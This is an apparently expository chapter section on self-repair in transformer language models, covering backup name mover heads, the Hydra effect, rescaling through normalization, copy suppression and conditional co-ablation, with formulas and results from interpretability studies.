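Li and Subramani compared the circuits for pairs of tasks and separated the components that a task's circuit shared with the other circuit from those it did not share. For five of the six tasks, zeroing the unshared components did at least as much damage to other tasks as to the task itself. Addition was an exception, as zeroing its unshared components removed 95% of the models' accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks.

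## Backup heads and self-repair

The calculations for heads A and B assumed that ablating A leaves B's output unchanged, but in a real model B's output can change. Ablating a head that copies "Mary" may cause a later head to start copying "Mary", so the ablation does less damage than the first head's contribution would suggest. Researchers call this self-repair. It differs from passive redundancy, where the remaining heads already contributed enough to produce the answer and don't change their behavior.

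The model doesn't detect the damage, and its weights stay fixed throughout the experiment. But every later component computes its output from the residual stream, which the ablation has changed. Let $a$ be the head's output, $a'$ its replacement, $x$ the rest of the residual vector at that point, and $R$ everything that later components add. Ignoring normalization, the ablation changes the logits by

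$$W_U(a' - a) \;+\; W_U\big[R(x + a') - R(x + a)\big]$$

The first term is the loss of the head's direct effect. The second is the response of later components, such as a head attending to a different token or an MLP neuron becoming less active. If the second term raises the logit that the first term lowers, the model has partly repaired itself.

### Removing the name movers

Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads by accident while checking that their IOI circuit was complete. They ablated all three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), and the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated path patching on the ablated model, heads that had previously helped a little were now the main contributors. They called eight of these heads backup name movers, choosing those outside the circuit's other classes whose effect exceeded 2%, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary.

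| Backup heads | Behavior before the ablation |
|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | similar to the name movers |
| 10.2, 11.9 | attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John", and copy both |
| 11.2 | attends more to the first "John", and copies it |
| 9.7 | attends to the second "John" |

The negative name movers changed too. They lowered the logit difference less than before, and head 10.7 even began to raise it.

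The label "backup" is misleading for two of the eight heads, 9.0 and 9.7. They are in the same layer as two of the name movers and one layer before the third. Heads in a layer run in parallel, so changes to the name movers cannot alter what these two heads write. They are on the list because they still contribute once the name movers are removed. If their measured effect grew, the cause must lie in later MLPs or in normalization.

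Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much the backup heads matter. With zero ablation and a single sentence template, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. They then removed the name movers again but froze the backup heads at their original outputs, so that the backup heads couldn't respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which is good evidence that this response sustains the model's performance. The further drop is about half of the 1.11 that the backup heads had added, probably because other components partly compensated.

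### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout was responsible for the backup heads. Dropout is a training technique that randomly sets some of a network's activations to zero, which discourages the network from relying on any one of them. A model trained this way might well develop heads that can take over when others are removed.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) is named after the monster in Greek myth that grows new heads when one is cut off. The paper also found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, which was trained without any form of dropout. Dropout therefore can't be necessary for self-repair, though it could still strengthen it in models like GPT-2. As another possible explanation, McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself might occasionally break a component, which would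 give an advantage to a model that could tolerate this.

The experiments used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. For each prompt, they ablated every attention layer and every MLP in turn, replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the ablation did less damage than the loss of the layer's direct effect alone would have done, even though an ablation can also disrupt later layers that use the output.

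To find out why, they recorded the direct effect of each later layer before and after the ablation. In one example, removing the attention heads in layer 18 caused those in layer 20 to contribute much more to the correct answer, while other attention layers barely changed. Many later MLPs lowered the logit of the most likely token in the intact model, and they did so less after the ablation.

At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the lost direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the compensation at that layer came from MLPs, but attention contributed more after ablations in earlier layers. The myth therefore describes only part of the result, because much of the restored logit came from MLPs that had stopped lowering the answer's logit.

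McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, a drastic change, and measured only the logit of the most likely token. Their results don't show which heads responded, or whether the responding layers also replaced information that other components needed.

### Measuring repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on general text. They define self-repair as

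$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the measured change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit. Replacing its output with one from an unrelated text brings its direct effect to about zero, so $\Delta\text{DE}$ is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. The value is negative if the logit falls by more than 0.5, which means that later components worked worse without the head.

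They applied this to models from several families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, using a million tokens of text for most of the smaller ones. Because a head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, they focused on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was highest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete, so ablating them still caused a small, noticeable loss on average.

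Self-repair was also very noisy. For a single head, later components might restore nearly all of the lost effect on one token and almost none on another. On some tokens they overcorrected, and the model did better without the head. Some heads with substantial direct effects, such as head 20.14 in Pythia-410M, showed no clear relationship between direct effect and measured loss. The regular pattern in Chinchilla therefore doesn't hold for single heads on general text, and researchers can't correct an ablation result by assuming that a fixed share of the effect, such as 70%, is hidden.

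Rushing and Nanda consider self-repair a less serious problem for circuit studies than it sounds. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so an important head can lose much of its measured effect and still stand out. The risk of missing a head is greater when it is near the threshold for inclusion, or when the task is narrow and the repair is almost complete. In IOI, for example, anyone who judged the name movers only by ablating them together would conclude that they hardly matter.

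### Repair through normalization

Some self-repair involves no later head or MLP. In each layer of Pythia-1B, attention and the MLP run in parallel, so only the final normalization and the unembedding come after the heads in the last layer. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for these heads too.

The final normalization divides the residual vector by a number $S$ that is proportional to its length. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the vector, especially when many components favor the same token. Removing the output then shortens the vector, and the model divides by a smaller number $S'$. If $\ell$ is the correct token's original logit and $d$ is the head's direct effect, ablating a last-layer head changes the logit by

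$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\ell \;-\; \frac{S}{S'}\, d$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is $+0.30$ and the second is $-0.51$, so the logit falls by 0.21 and the self-repair is 0.29. With a direct effect of 0.2, the logit would rise by about 0.1, even though that effect is positive.

The type of ablation affects the ratio. For head 11.2 in Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero ablation can shorten the vector a lot because it removes the head's output without replacing it.

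Averaged over many layers, rescaling restored around 30% of a head's direct effect, with values capped between 0 and 100%. Elsewhere, Rushing and Nanda describe the figure as possibly 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. For example, if all mechanisms together restored 60% of the direct effect, rescaling's 30% would be half of the repair. They advise treating the number as a rough indication that rescaling matters.

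Rescaling probably shouldn't count as repair, because it multiplies all the logits by the same factor and so can't restore information that only the ablated head supplied. If the remaining components give "Mary" and "John" equal logits, rescaling leaves those logits equal.

### Less erasure and less suppression

Measured self-repair can also arise when a later component counteracts a head's output, because ablating the head leaves that component nothing to counteract. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later MLP reads that output and subtracts 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by 0.3 and the measured self-repair is 0.7, even though no component has taken over the head's role. The same would happen with the erasing heads that Janiak and colleagues found in GELU-4L.

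Rushing and Nanda traced part of this effect in MLPs to individual neurons. When they ablated head 30.8 in Llama-7B, the most helpful of the last MLP's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases studied. In Pythia-160M, most of the top neurons were erasing neurons, which had been lowering the correct logit and lowered it less after a head was ablated. But the top neurons varied from text to text. For head 10.11, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, in directions that largely cancelled out, so a few erasing neurons don't fully explain the effect.

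Copy suppression works similarly, since head 10.7 has less to suppress when the copying heads are gone. McDougall and colleagues measured its share of the repair in IOI. They ablated name movers, recorded how much each later component's contribution to the logit difference changed, and divided each change by the total:

$$\text{share}_c = \frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

Here $x_c$ and $y_c$ are the contributions of component $c$ before and after the ablation. The two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39%.

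The name movers' output enters the queries of both the backup heads and the negative heads, but with opposite effects. When a name mover copies "Mary", the backup heads attend less to "Mary" and the negative heads attend more. Without the name movers, the backup heads attend to "Mary" more and copy it, while the negative heads attend to it less and suppress it less, and both changes raise the logit difference. McDougall and colleagues found these relationships in the weights by multiplying a name mover's OV matrix with the later heads' QK matrices.

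This explains the repair only in outline, because McDougall and colleagues don't know which part of the later heads' input is most important. Further tests suggested that it isn't the direction that raises the logit of "Mary", although that would be the obvious signal for those heads to respond to.

### Iterative inference

Rushing and Nanda discuss the iterative inference hypothesis as a possible explanation for why a model would contain heads that copy a name only if no earlier head has done so. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the prediction, and many layers reduce its remaining error. Several heads can perform the same function, and the first one to perform it also signals that it has been done. Ablating that head removes the signal, so a later head performs the function instead.

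To see what this would mean for ablation, suppose the correct logit should rise by 1 and each of three heads in successive layers adds half of what is still missing.

| Ablated head | First head adds | Second head adds | Third head adds | Total | Drop | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 | – | – |
| First | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
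| Third | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0 |

The first head has four times the direct effect of the third, yet ablating either one reduces performance by the same amount. The repair is incomplete, as in real models.

Some evidence supports the hypothesis. On general text, the backup heads sometimes move names even when every other head is intact. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads also began to move names. This fits Elhelo and Geva's finding that most backup heads have weights that can copy names. Rushing and Nanda also found heads that write less when their own output is added to their input. Head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium does this, and the reduction is proportional to the amount added, as one would expect if its output signaled that the job was done.

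Other heads write more in response to their own output, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. Rushing and Nanda have the impression that previous-token and induction heads don't show self-repair. Functions that depend on a long chain of earlier heads, such as S-inhibition, would also be hard to repeat in layer after layer. The hypothesis may therefore apply mainly to simple functions in late layers, such as copying a name.

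### How much is an artifact of ablation?

Ablation can produce combinations of activations that no real text would produce and that the model was not trained to handle. Normalization, which has nothing to do with damage, accounts for part of the self-repair effect. This finding made Rushing and Nanda more cautious about their initial assumption that self-repair is purposeful. To limit such side effects, they suggest avoiding zero ablation, freezing the normalization factor, or patching single paths instead of whole components.

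Experiments on intact models help separate ordinary behavior from reactions to damage. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the outputs of successive layers during normal runs. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's output partly opposed that of the layer before, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. MLPs did most of the correcting, and the pattern emerged gradually during pretraining.

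Patrawala and colleagues scaled each layer's output up and down to test whether the next layer was responding to it. The next layer's opposition grew almost in proportion to that output. When they removed the output, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output, especially in the first part of the model. This looks like repair, but they warn that such extreme changes don't occur in normal runs and that another mechanism could be responsible.

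They also calculated how the next layer responds to small changes in particular directions. If a change $\Delta$ along one direction makes the next layer add $\lambda\Delta$, the total change is $(1+\lambda)\Delta$. They looked at the 50 directions with the largest shares of the earlier layer's output, which together accounted for at least 15% of its variance. For these directions, $\lambda$ clustered around −1 and 0.5. When $\lambda$ is −1, the next layer cancels what the earlier layer wrote in that direction. Ablating that part of the earlier layer's output would make no difference to later layers, and an analyst who compared this with the direct effect would record complete self-repair. When $\lambda$ is 0.5, the ablation would remove one and a half times as much as the direct effect suggests.

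So some apparent repair in these models probably occurs because an ordinary correction no longer takes place. But Patrawala and colleagues found no such pattern in GPT-2, so a missing correction can't explain the backup name movers.

In the "Aunt Sally" experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Kamath and colleagues used a gentler intervention than ablation, removing only one feature from the keys of selected heads. When they also froze the other heads' attention patterns, they had to alter fewer than half as many heads to stop the model from repeating "Sally".

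This difference suggests that other heads shift their attention when the first ones stop attending. Passive redundancy alone wouldn't explain it, because heads that already attended to "Sally" would keep doing so with their patterns frozen, and the model would be just as hard to change. Kamath and colleagues propose the shift in attention only in a note, as a hypothesis for later work, and don't identify the heads that compensate.

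### Finding backup heads systematically

If a head becomes important only after others are gone, ablating it in the intact model won't reveal it. Gong and colleagues therefore measure every head twice, once with a chosen set of heads in place and once with that set removed. They call this conditional co-ablation. A head's score is the growth in its effect:

$$\text{growth}_u = E(\text{ablating } u \text{ after removing the set}) - E(\text{ablating } u \text{ in the intact model})$$

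The size $E$ of an effect covers the whole vocabulary, so the method doesn't need to know the correct answer. If an ablation changes the logit of token $i$ by $v_i$, and the intact model gives that token a probability of $p_i$, then

$$E = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar{v})^2, \qquad \bar{v} = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

averaged over prompts. A head whose effect is 0.1 in the intact model and 0.9 after the removal gets a score of 0.8. A head with an effect of 2 in both cases gets zero, however important it is.

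Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small and ranked the other 141 heads to see whether the eight backup heads would rank highest. They report ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking gets 0.5.

| What the ranking uses | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head in the intact model | 0.603 |
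| Best gradient-based estimate from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| Growth in direct effect on the two names' logit difference | 0.971 |

The backup heads are unlikely to be a side effect of normalization, because the score for conditional co-ablation rose to 0.983 when Gong and colleagues froze the normalization factor. The score was between 0.941 and 0.974 for each of four ways of replacing a head's output. The response was also specific to the heads removed, since the ranking scored only 0.40 when they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at a similar depth.

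The benchmark favors this kind of method, however, because Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads by their effect on the two names after the name movers were ablated, which is close to what the growth scores measure. Despite the high ROC-AUC, only four of the eight were among the first eight heads in the ranking. A perfect score might not be desirable, because two of the eight, heads 9.0 and 9.7, can't respond to the ablation.

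The heads that the method ranked highest do contribute to the repair. With the name movers removed, freezing the top eight lowered the logit difference by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads. Adding them to a circuit that lacked the backup heads also brought its response to losing the name movers closer to the full model's, reducing the gap from 0.47 to 0.24. But they are an imperfect substitute for the eight documented backup heads. Removing them along with the name movers gave a logit difference 0.99 away from the result of removing those eight instead, not much closer than the 1.24 for random heads.

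A simpler method that needs no ablation found the backup heads almost as well, scoring 0.93. It ranks heads by how closely the size of their output rises and falls with that of the name movers. The backup heads are therefore active in the intact model on many of the same prompts as the name movers, even where they have little effect on the answer.

Evidence beyond this one circuit is weaker. Gong and colleagues tested 12 further cases, covering name mover, S-inhibition, induction and duplicate token heads. They froze each remaining head in turn to measure how much it contributed to the repair. The growth scores correlated positively with this measure in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the induction heads that the method selected completed a circuit better than random heads did, but they did better than each model's next strongest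 induction heads in only five of the eight.
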